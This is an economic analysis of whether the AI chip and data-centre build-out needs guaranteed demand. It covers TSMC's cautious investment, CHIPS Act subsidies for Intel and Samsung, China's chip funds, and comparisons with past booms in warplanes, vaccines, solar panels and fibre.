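In January an analyst asked Wei about talk of an AI bubble. Wei said he was "also very nervous about it". He had spent three or four months talking to his customers, such as AI chip designers, and to their customers, mainly the cloud companies. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich".

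By July he was worried about adding up his customers' forecasts. He believed that each customer told him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." For example, two cloud companies might each expect to win the same large customer and order chips to serve it. Both forecasts would be honest, but the total would count that customer twice. Global Crossing made a related mistake in the 1990s, when it did not expect so many rivals to build for the same traffic.

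TSMC therefore discounts its customers' forecasts and checks that they can use the chips. In July it said it was tracking individual data centres, including their buildings and racks, so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect building work and power supplies in the United States. On the day of the October call, shares in several Asian technology companies fell sharply, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep paying for so much building. Park (2026), in the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that TSMC had seen no sign of slowing demand and had considered the cloud companies' finances as well as power.

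These checks are good evidence that customers will install the chips TSMC makes in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence that the chips will earn back their cost. The cloud companies' order books depend heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Wei checked with the cloud companies, but the people and businesses who ultimately pay for AI are those companies' customers or buyers further down the chain.

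TSMC has two other protections. It doesn't lend to its customers or invest in its customers' customers, as Wei confirmed in July, so a slump would not also leave it with bad loans, as one did Lucent. TSMC's advanced fabs can also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. This is an advantage over a bomber plant, but it is shrinking. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If AI demand failed after that, phone makers would use some of the spare capacity but could not fill most of it.

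If AI's share of advanced output rises from 60% to 86%, as in the same estimate, AI gets 43% more wafers (the silicon discs on which fabs make chips) even if no new fab opens. A forecast of compute can include this gain only once, because after AI uses nearly all of the advanced capacity, further growth has to come from better chips and new fabs.

### Thompson's argument

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argued that TSMC's excessive caution was hurting everyone else. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had told investors that they could not meet demand for AI, and Wei had said that the shortage was of chips, not power. Thompson attributed the shortage to TSMC's flat spending from 2022 to 2024, which limited chip supply in 2026 because fabs take years to build.

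Thompson accepts that TSMC acted rationally, but denies that it made the risk disappear. If TSMC builds too many fabs, it is left with the empty ones, but if it builds too few, the cloud companies lose sales. These lost sales are harder to see because no cloud company will go bankrupt from a lack of chips, but he thinks they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

TSMC's interests differ greatly from its customers', apparently because an extra AI chip is worth far more to the company that rents it out than to the foundry that makes it, while the foundry bears the cost of an empty fab. According to TSMC's accounts, AI accelerators, the main chips in AI data centres, brought in somewhat more than $20 billion in 2025, a little under a fifth of its $122 billion revenue. The large American technology companies spent over ten times as much on capital projects in nine months, and they expect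 to earn back more than they spend. Vaccine makers had a similar problem in 2020, when a dose was worth much more to society than anyone was paying for it.

In theory the customers could solve this by paying TSMC more. Thompson thinks that asking TSMC to build more just means asking it to take back a risk it has already refused. He argues that TSMC will invest more only if it fears losing business to a competitor, whose own fabs would add still more capacity. He concludes that the cloud companies and chip designers should help Samsung or Intel become a real alternative.

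This is consistent with the theory of waiting to invest, in which fear of a rival is one reason to build early. Wei says a chip designer needs two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and another one or two to raise production, so TSMC's customers cannot easily leave and TSMC risks little by waiting to build.

But Thompson's remedy is hard to carry out. If a company moves its chips to Samsung or Intel, a bad process could ruin its product, and if the move succeeds, its rivals will also benefit from the extra capacity, so each company would prefer the others to go first. The new fabs would also take years to build, and if demand had fallen by then, the industry would have a glut like the one in solar panels.

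### Whether competition moved TSMC

TSMC has raised the midpoint of its planned 2026 spending by about 15% since Thompson wrote. In July Wei said the main reason was that demand kept rising and customers were pressing for more capacity. He also cited higher equipment prices, which means part of the increase buys no extra output.

Wei did not mention competition in that answer. In April he had said that TSMC prepared capacity to meet customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". But when another analyst asked in July how TSMC decided what to build, he said the company always considered the competition and called that "number one". By October he was saying TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

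Competitors had made some progress in the meantime. Samsung had won orders for some of Tesla's chips and had started to supply Nvidia's data-centre business, according to Chiam and colleagues. Customers were also looking at Intel's technology for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. Wei said he welcomed this because a shortage of packaging was limiting TSMC's chip sales, though he had less reason to welcome competition in making the chips.

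It is hard to tell whether demand or competition led TSMC to spend more, because the two rose together. Customers went to Samsung and Intel because TSMC was short of capacity. The simplest reading is that demand caused most of the increase, since spending stayed close to a third of revenue and had already risen by 37% in 2025. If so, Thompson was wrong that only competition could make TSMC invest more.

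He was right that higher spending would not quickly end the shortage. In January Bajarin put the shortfall at 20% to 25% of the wafers that customers would have bought. In July an analyst said that he and others assumed demand for the most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". In October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, and Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

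TSMC is also adding its newest capacity much faster than it used to. Park reports that its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Dong (2026) reports in Wallstreetcn that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, compared with about 25% a year for 3-nanometre from 2022 to 2027. A new process always grows quickly from a small base, so comparing the two rates exaggerates the change. In July TSMC said both rates had risen since it published them.

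TSMC can still slow down. In July it promised another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but Wei refused to give a timetable and said it would depend on the market. Such a promise costs TSMC little until it starts to build.

### Advance payments and long contracts

A foundry's customers could take on some of the risk by paying before they receive chips. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that some TSMC customers might have to prepay, and that wafer prices could rise by up to 20% in 2027.

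Higher prices and advance payments affect a builder differently. Suppose a plant costs 100 and earns 200 if demand holds and 25 if it fails. To break even on average, the builder needs a 43% chance that demand holds. If customers pay 20% more when demand holds, the plant earns 240 in that case and the chance needed falls to 35%, but the builder still loses 75 if demand fails. Suppose instead that a customer pays 25 in advance for chips and forfeits the money if it never collects them. If demand holds, the builder earns the same total but receives part of it early. If demand fails and the customer collects nothing, the builder loses 50 instead of 75. The chance needed falls to 33%.

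An advance payment reduces the builder's risk only if the customer would otherwise have cancelled. If the customer would have bought the chips even in a slump, the payment gives the builder cash sooner but doesn't change what the plant earns. Making the payment refundable would weaken the protection further. CoreWeave's and IREN's customers already pay large sums in advance, but TSMC needs the cash less than a neocloud does. TSMC would gain mainly by learning which forecasts its customers were willing to back with money.

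Orders without such a penalty are weaker evidence. Dong cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that Apple, Nvidia, AMD and others had increased their 2-nanometre bookings by 10% to 20%. Customers who fear a shortage have reason to book more than they need, and in a slump they would want to cancel.

Memory makers have more experience with selling under contract, and their recent history shows that contracts can hold back supply as well as encourage it. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Its makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, sell it at prices agreed in advance. Chiam and colleagues describe how the price of ordinary memory then rose so fast that it became about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so. The makers lost their reason to switch more wafers to AI memory, and customers who wanted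 more of it would probably have to pay above the contract price.

A fixed price protects memory buyers during a shortage, when the market price would be higher. It protects the maker during a glut only if the contract is take-or-pay, and only until the contract ends. Chiam and colleagues expected the next round of price negotiations for high-bandwidth memory to finish in 2027. A price that can be renegotiated that soon makes a maker's revenue predictable for a year, but it is a poor basis for financing a fab that will take several years to build and more to pay for itself. To support that financing, a contract would need to run well beyond the fab's opening and set a minimum payment that the customer would owe even after cancelling.

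### Terafab

A customer could go further and own the fab. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, have started a project called Terafab to make their own chips. When an analyst raised it in April, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts" in the business and that a newcomer would need as many years as everyone else to build a fab and bring it to full output.

By October TSMC was negotiating with Terafab about using its capacity, but they had not reached an agreement. Wei said that several arrangements were possible as long as TSMC ran the fab. TSMC was also studying sites in Texas for its own expansion. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain saw the October call as a sign that TSMC was using its bargaining power more openly.

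If Musk's companies paid for the fab and TSMC ran it, the arrangement would resemble the Defense Plant Corporation's lease to Packard in 1940. That would reverse the situation Thompson complained about, because the customer that wants more chips would carry the risk of building too much. Running the fab would also help TSMC keep its methods from a customer that wants to become a competitor.

But the War Department wanted the engines for its own use, while SpaceX rents many of its AI chips to Anthropic and Google, which can both leave at short notice. If demand for compute fell, SpaceX could lose those customers while it was still paying for the fab. Tesla would use some of the fab's chips in its cars, but a fab built for AI would probably make far more than Tesla needs. Terafab would also compete with TSMC for scarce equipment. On Wei's schedule, a fab begun in early 2027 would reach full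 output in 2030 at the earliest.

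## Public money for chip factories in the United States and China

TSMC can build cautiously because its customers have few alternatives. The American and Chinese governments have both spent heavily because they wanted more chips made at home than private companies planned to make there. The United States has mainly subsidized building fabs. China has done the same, and has also pressed its own companies to buy the chips.

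### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for grants to chip manufacturers and their suppliers and allowed it to lend or guarantee up to $75 billion. The grants equal less than eight months of TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026.

The act also created a tax credit with no overall limit. The credit at first covered 25% of the cost of a chip factory's buildings and equipment, according to The Tax Adviser's *CHIPS Act final regs offer many taxpayer friendly provisions*. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after that year. A company can treat the credit as a tax payment, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, so even one that owes no tax can collect it. At 35%, the credit on a $30 billion factory could be worth $10.5 billion.

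Only projects that start construction by 31 December 2026 qualify for the credit. A House bill, *H.R. 3204* (2025), would have raised the rate and moved the deadline to the end of 2030, but Congress adopted only the higher rate. OpenAI later asked for the credit to cover AI data centres too.

The deadline gives companies a strong reason to start construction by the end of 2026, but not to finish quickly. A company that has started can slow down and watch demand without losing the credit, as long as it stays within the limits on construction time.

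In Pindyck's widget factory example, a grant is an expensive way to persuade a builder not to wait. A promised minimum price could do it at an average cost of $86, but a grant available this year or next would have to be about $158, or 20% of what the factory costs. The grant costs more because the builder collects it even if demand is strong, when the promise would cost nothing.

The results of the act have depended heavily on whether a company already had customers. TSMC, which had more orders than it could fill, began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and has since expanded its plans there. Wolfspeed, which makes power chips for electric cars, had a preliminary offer of up to $750 million when it filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, after demand from car makers fell short of its forecasts. Intel and Samsung were between these extremes. They had large grants but few outside customers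 for their most advanced processes.

### Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas

| | Intel, New Albany, Ohio | Samsung, Taylor, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2022 | November 2021 |
| Planned investment | $28 billion for two fabs | More than $37 billion for the part tied to federal funding |
| First planned opening | 2025 | 2024 |
| Federal grants | Part of $7.9 billion for Intel's sites in four states | Up to $4.7 billion, cut from $6.4 billion |
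| Spent so far | More than $5 billion by the end of 2025 | More than $17 billion by December 2026 |
| Main outside customer | None announced | Tesla, $16.5 billion, until 2033 |
| Current schedule | First fab to start in 2030 or 2031, second in 2032 | Trial production by the end of 2026, mass production in 2027 |

Intel has traditionally made chips mainly for its own products. Under Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive until the end of 2024, it planned to build fabs first and then find outside customers to help fill them. John Vinh, an analyst quoted in WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), said Intel was much less disciplined in those years about securing customer commitments before building.

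In February 2025 Intel postponed its first Ohio fab by about five years. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) said that work would continue slowly and could speed up "if customer demand warrants". Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive the next month, slowed the project further. By the end of 2025 Intel had spent less than a fifth of the planned $28 billion. In August 2026 a county official told WYSU that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive.

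This is a fairly cheap way to wait, because machines usually account for most of a fab's cost. Intel can put up the building and decide later whether to install the machines. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* reported in October 2026 that workers had installed a main truss. The delay may also have increased the subsidy. If the whole $28 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $9.8 billion at the new rate, compared with $7 billion if the site had opened in 2025 as planned. Some of Intel's suppliers have delayed their plants nearby.

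Waiting had a downside, though, because Intel ran out of capacity after cancelling fabs in three countries, as James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Sales of its server processors rose by almost 80% in a year as AI agents created more work for ordinary processors, and Intel told investors in October 2026 that the shortage could last into 2028. An Ohio fab that opened in 2025 might have helped, but only if Intel's newest process, which it was still improving in late 2026, had worked well enough to fill the fab with good chips.

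Samsung's construction in Texas stalled through 2024 and into 2025 for similar reasons. Reports at the time blamed a lack of committed customers and too many faulty chips, according to *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware). Samsung did not find its subsidies enough to go ahead. Its grant was about 13% of the investment tied to it, and the tax credit was then 25%, so together they would cover at most 38 of the example plant's cost of 100. With that support, the builder would need a 21% chance of success instead of 43%, but would still lose 37 if demand failed.

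In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chips, which Samsung will make in Taylor, Texas. Samsung moved equipment into the plant in April 2026. The town's mayor said workers had largely finished the foundations of a second fab by August 2026 (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*). Samsung also plans to make Tesla's earlier AI5 chip in Taylor (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

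Tesla's order is much too small to fill the fab. Samsung wants to process about 50,000 wafers a month in Taylor. At an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, a full site would bring in $12 billion a year. Mass production of AI6 will probably begin in late 2027, so Tesla would pay about $2.7 billion a year until 2033, less than a quarter of a full site's revenue. Samsung will also write off its equipment over five years, and EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* predicts that this will reduce its early earnings.

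A partial order can still matter a great deal to a foundry, because one well-known customer shows others that the process works. It also reduces the loss if no other customers sign up, provided Tesla has to pay for chips it doesn't collect. But the timing doesn't prove that Tesla's order restarted the project. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in 2025, and Samsung could pay for the fab from record memory profits. The tax deadline also gave Samsung a reason to start the second fab by the end of 2026, even without customers for it.

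Neither Tesla nor the government can solve the problem of faulty chips with money alone. Only about 55% of the chips from Samsung's 2-nanometre process reportedly work, which is too few to make a profit, and Tesla's AI6 chip has been delayed by about six months.

### The government becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the American government agreed to take shares in Intel in return for subsidies it had already awarded. Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Defense Department. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can also buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of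 its foundry business.

Intel had little choice, judging by court papers described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to think of the offer as a negotiation, and advised the company to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. The directors recorded that they found the proposed terms unattractive, but approved the deal two days later. A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

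Turning a grant into shares removes most of its benefit to the existing owners. With a grant of 25, the builder of the plant that costs 100 needed only a 29% chance of success. If the government instead pays 25 for a quarter of the plant, it also takes a quarter of the income, and the builder needs a 43% chance, the same as with no help. The government shares the loss, so the builder loses 56 if demand fails, compared with 50 under the grant and 75 with no help. Intel's owners did slightly worse than the builder in this example, because the government bought its shares below the market price.

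The agreement also weakened the link between public money and new factories. The Commerce Department had been paying CHIPS grants as companies reached agreed milestones, and it could reclaim some of the money. Intel received its remaining grants early, and the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion already paid. That made Intel financially stronger but gave it less reason to finish any particular fab.

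The government's stake in Intel has gained value so far. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that it was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record share price in June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November, 2.75 times what the government paid. Warren had objected that the public carried the risk of AI investment while private investors kept the gains. A shareholding partly answers that objection by giving the public a share of the gains. Intel raised $23 billion by selling shares in August 2026, more than twice what the government had provided in all.

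None of this committed the government to buy Intel's chips. Secure Enclave comes closest, but the military needs far too few advanced chips to fill a large fab. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel's shares in a deal that closed in December 2025, and officials may have privately influenced other companies. But Intel did not announce an outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production, until 18 November 2026. Tan did not name the customer, according to Rojas (2026), *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*.

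Intel's foundry business still depends mostly on Intel. In the third quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $411 million of its $6.7 billion revenue, or about 6%, and part of that came from a programme that will not recur, according to AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings* (2026). Li (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the business made an operating loss of $1.85 billion. Intel plans to spend $20 billion on capital projects in 2026 and considerably more in 2027, as it prepares its next process, 14A, for production in 2028. Its managers say they will invest only when they see clear evidence of customer demand.

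Some customers may soon provide that evidence. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity. Intel had about $54 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its finance chief said it didn't need to raise money, so an advance payment would matter mainly as a commitment, as at TSMC.

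### Moving fabs and adding fabs

The American subsidies have probably changed where companies build more than how much they build. In *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the American share of world chipmaking capacity would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032, but would fall to 8% without the CHIPS Act. The estimate may be generous because the association represents companies that receive the subsidies, and it doesn't cover the effect on total world capacity.

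Two facts suggest that the total rose by much less. TSMC's capital expenditure has stayed at about a third of its revenue, and its Arizona fabs come out of the same budget as its Taiwanese ones. American fabs also cost more. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that a new one would cost about 30% more over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to other governments' incentives. Much of the American subsidy therefore offsets this higher cost instead of adding wafer production. Samsung's Texas fab is more likely to be new capacity, since Samsung has few customers to move there from its Korean plants, but the project was stalled until Tesla placed an order.

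Subsidies can be too small even to change where a project is built. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost its owner $338 million, while opening a year late would cost $543 million. Chips and servers make up most of the cost and have similar prices everywhere, so only a very large subsidy would make one country clearly more attractive than another. The paper advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of spending public money.

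In the model, customers rent the data centre as soon as it opens, so delay is very expensive. Intel faced the opposite problem in Ohio, where opening before it had customers would have meant paying for idle machines.

### China's chip funds

China's government has mostly supported chipmakers by buying shares in them. It set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The three total nearly $100 billion, about two and a half times the CHIPS Act's grants. The finance ministry is a leading shareholder in the funds, and six state banks provided about a third of the third fund's money.

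In 2020 China's second national chip fund and a similar Shanghai fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in a subsidiary of SMIC, China's largest foundry. The subsidiary runs SMIC's most advanced fab in Shanghai. SMIC's share of it fell from about 50% to 39%, so the state took on much of the risk. In 2024 SMIC's capital expenditure was about $7.3 billion, or roughly 90% of its revenue, a rate few private shareholders would tolerate for long. TSMC, which had far more orders for advanced chips, spent about a third of its revenue.

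Chinese local governments backed their own chip plants, as they had with solar panels, and wasted some of the money. The best-known failure was Hongxin Semiconductor in Wuhan, which announced a project worth 128 billion yuan and collapsed in 2020 without selling a chip.

### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips in China. That helped Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, because its customers could no longer buy the strongest alternative. But Nvidia still sold weaker versions, and many Chinese companies preferred them to Huawei's chips, partly because their software already ran on Nvidia's.

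In 2025 China's government began to shut out those versions as well. The Financial Times reported in September that the internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Local governments also offered cheaper electricity to data centres that used Chinese chips.

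These rules come closer to guaranteed demand than anything in the CHIPS Act. They removed much of the risk that customers would choose Nvidia, the largest commercial risk for Huawei and SMIC. The protection became more valuable in December 2025, when President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to China.

The rules still do not require anyone to order a set number of chips, and a technology company that cuts its spending on AI owes Huawei nothing. In a general slump, Huawei would have a larger share of a smaller market. The lack of guaranteed orders mattered little in 2025, because Chinese companies wanted many more chips than Huawei could make.

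### What demand could not buy

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's maximum, but he was defending the controls and had a reason to give a low estimate. Both figures are far below Nvidia's sales of millions of chips a year.

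Chinese fabs cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC and Samsung use to print the smallest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. The government has also restricted exports of the best machines of the previous generation. SMIC makes Huawei's chips on older machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so a fab of a given cost produces fewer working chips.

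AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled some beforehand, and Huawei had obtained a large number of processor dies that TSMC made for another Chinese company. These stocks allowed Huawei to sell more chips in 2025 than Chinese fabs alone could have supported, but the stocks would run out.

When aluminium ran short in 1942 and vaccine supplies ran short in 2020, the American government could require suppliers to serve war plants or vaccine makers first, because most of the suppliers were American companies. China's government has no such power over ASML or over the Korean companies that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. More money or firmer orders would have helped SMIC build more production lines with older machines, but would not have helped it obtain newer ones.

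China has therefore tried to create its own toolmakers in the same way. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule gives those suppliers a protected market, though it may slow the fabs that have to use their machines. The same month, Reuters described a prototype chipmaking machine in Shenzhen that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to have working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

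## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the cases, the promise to pay ended long before the factory would have worn out. The table compares the cases and lists the American and Chinese chip programmes separately. Growth means growth in output unless otherwise noted. The figures for AI data centres cover all AI chips sold, not only those that labs rent.

| Case | Who promised to pay | How long, against the asset's life | Fastest year | Sustained growth | Who lost when demand fell |
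|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warplanes | The American and British governments | A year or two of orders; factories could last for decades, but the government owned most of them | 3.7-fold by weight, 1941 | 2.6-fold a year, 1940–44 | The government, and the workers |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Governments, some of them before the trials ended | Mostly a year or two; plants last much longer | Almost nothing to 11.2 billion doses, 2021 | None: Pfizer's and Moderna's sales fell by about two thirds in 2023 | Governments with surplus doses, and firms whose vaccines failed |
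| Solar panels | Electricity customers, by law, to owners of panels; nobody to panel makers | 20 years, most of a panel's life; nothing for the factories | 1.9-fold, 2010 | 1.4-fold a year, 2000–24 | Panel makers, their lenders and probably local governments |
| American fibre | Nobody | No promise; trenches last for decades | 1.3-fold (spending), 2000 | 1.2-fold a year (spending), 1996–2000 | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers |
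| AI data centres | AI labs, whose own customers have promised little | Seven to ten years for the largest cloud contracts; about six for servers | About 6-fold, 2023 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | No slump yet; the labs' shareholders would lose first, then the cloud companies |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | OpenAI, with Nvidia covering up to $105 billion | A 20-year lease; the guarantee can end sooner | Opens in 2028 | – | No slump yet; the builders before it opens, Nvidia afterwards |
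| TSMC's fabs | Nobody, beyond ordinary orders | Short, against four or five years before a process earns most of its profit | 1.5-fold (planned spending), 2026 | 1.15-fold a year (spending), 2022–26 | No slump yet; TSMC's shareholders |
| American chip subsidies | Taxpayers pay part of the building cost; few buyers have promised orders | Tesla's contract with Samsung runs to 2033 | – | – | Wolfspeed's investors, when it went bankrupt |
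| Chinese chip funds | State funds own shares, and officials steer buyers to Chinese chips | No fixed term | 2-fold, Huawei's plan for its leading chip, 2026 | – | Backers of failed plants, including local governments |

The American government avoided the problem of short orders in 1940 by owning the factories. Unusually, the AI labs have promised to pay for longer than the servers will last. But their own customers have promised them very little, so a ten-year contract with a lab may protect a builder less than a two-year order from a government.

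### Growth, like for like

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is close to the growth of warplane output by weight, but much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

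Two other sets of figures are consistent with that. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put total chip sales at about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars, a 1.6-fold rise. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rising from about $250 billion in 2024 to a planned $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, or about 1.7-fold a year.

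The next table separates the sources of growth. The AI row compares the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip. The solar money figure is the growth in output adjusted for the 91% fall in price.

| Growth per year | Number | Physical size | Performance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warplanes, 1940–44 | 2.0 | 2.6 (airframe weight) | – | 2.3 |
| Solar panels, 2004–19 | – | 1.4 (watts) | – | 1.2 |
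| American fibre, 1996–2000 | – | 1.2 (owned route miles) | 2.5 (best equipment on every route) | 1.2 |
| AI chips, 2024–25 | 1.2 | 2.0 (rated power) | 2.9 (computing power) | 1.8 |

Manufacturers sold only 20% more AI chips than a year earlier, but the average chip was about 2.4 times as powerful. The number of chips understates the growth in factory work, as the number of planes did once the armed services switched from trainers to heavy bombers. Nvidia's B200, for example, contains two large processor dies, while the older H100 has one. Rated power, the electricity the chips draw at full load, is probably the best match for airframe weight, and it doubled. Performance grew unusually fast that year because buyers were moving to a new generation of chips. Over a longer period, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power and cost of the leading machines both doubled every year,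 while the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year.

On comparable measures, the AI build-out has grown more slowly than warplane production but much faster, in money terms, than the solar or fibre industries. It also started from a larger base than the American aircraft industry, which delivered about 2,000 military planes in 1939.

Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, puts AI capital spending at an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, more than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecoms took in their booms. That average probably includes spending still to come, because the four companies' plans for 2026 equal only a little over 2% of American GDP. Private investors have spent a larger share before. Odlyzko estimates that British railway investors of the 1840s spent around 6% of national income a year for about five years.

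### Whether record growth needs a guarantee

AI is good evidence that very fast growth does not need a state guarantee. Spending on AI chips has grown faster than spending on solar panels did with government support, and no government has promised to buy the compute.

The cases that seem to support the claim are also a biased sample. People remember the bombers and vaccines that helped win a war and end an epidemic, but few remember the New Orleans aircraft plant that delivered two planes or the Wuhan chipmaker that never sold a chip. Private expansions that succeeded quietly are just as easy to overlook. Ford's output of the Model T grew about 16-fold between 1909 and 1913, roughly doubling each year, without government orders.

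The fibre boom shows that private money can pay for fast growth based on a bad forecast, but also that this funding can stop abruptly. Telecoms spending took more than a decade to recover, whereas solar output stalled for only a year or two when Germany and Italy cut their support. Guarantees seem to have mattered most when a builder had no money of its own, as with Moderna, or when nobody else wanted the product, as with bombers, and neither condition applies to most AI compute today.

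Guaranteed demand is not enough for fast expansion either. China's government gave Huawei a protected market but could not get it the best lithography machines. Samsung's Texas fab has subsidies and a large customer but still makes too many faulty chips.

A private company can also promise to buy. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases under multi-year agreements for equipment, energy and other needs. That is more than 20 times the grants in the CHIPS Act. A supplier with such a contract has something close to guaranteed demand, because Google earns most of its money from advertising. Unlike a government, Google made these commitments because it expects demand for AI to hold.

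### Why private money might keep going

Customers still want more compute than the cloud companies can supply. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue had grown 48% in a year at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and had more than doubled at Google Cloud. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

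Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The major model providers' revenue has also grown, rising fivefold in a year according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Rivalry gives companies another reason to build, because a company that builds too little may lose customers for good. McKinsey lists this race for proprietary capacity among the main forces behind data-centre investment, along with governments' wish for technological independence. Rivalry makes spending more persistent but not more profitable. Global Crossing's competitors also thought they had to be in the market.

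Chip prices also have some room to fall. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, so if demand weakened, it could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of 50%. The same money would then buy twice as many chips, provided that fabs could make them. Google and Amazon already pay less by designing their own chips. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's sixth-generation chip gives about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. That comparison favors Google because it uses Google's own cost rather than the price an outside customer would pay.

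The cloud companies were rich when the boom began, which is the usual reason for expecting them to last longer than the telecoms start-ups of the 1990s. Their cash is now running down. Free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capital projects, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the four largest spenders. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in that quarter.

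The large cloud companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that they issued about $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025, and are expected to issue $159 billion in 2026. They can probably borrow much more, since they are still very profitable. But lenders, unlike shareholders, gain nothing if AI does better than expected, and they will want more certainty about demand as the debt grows.

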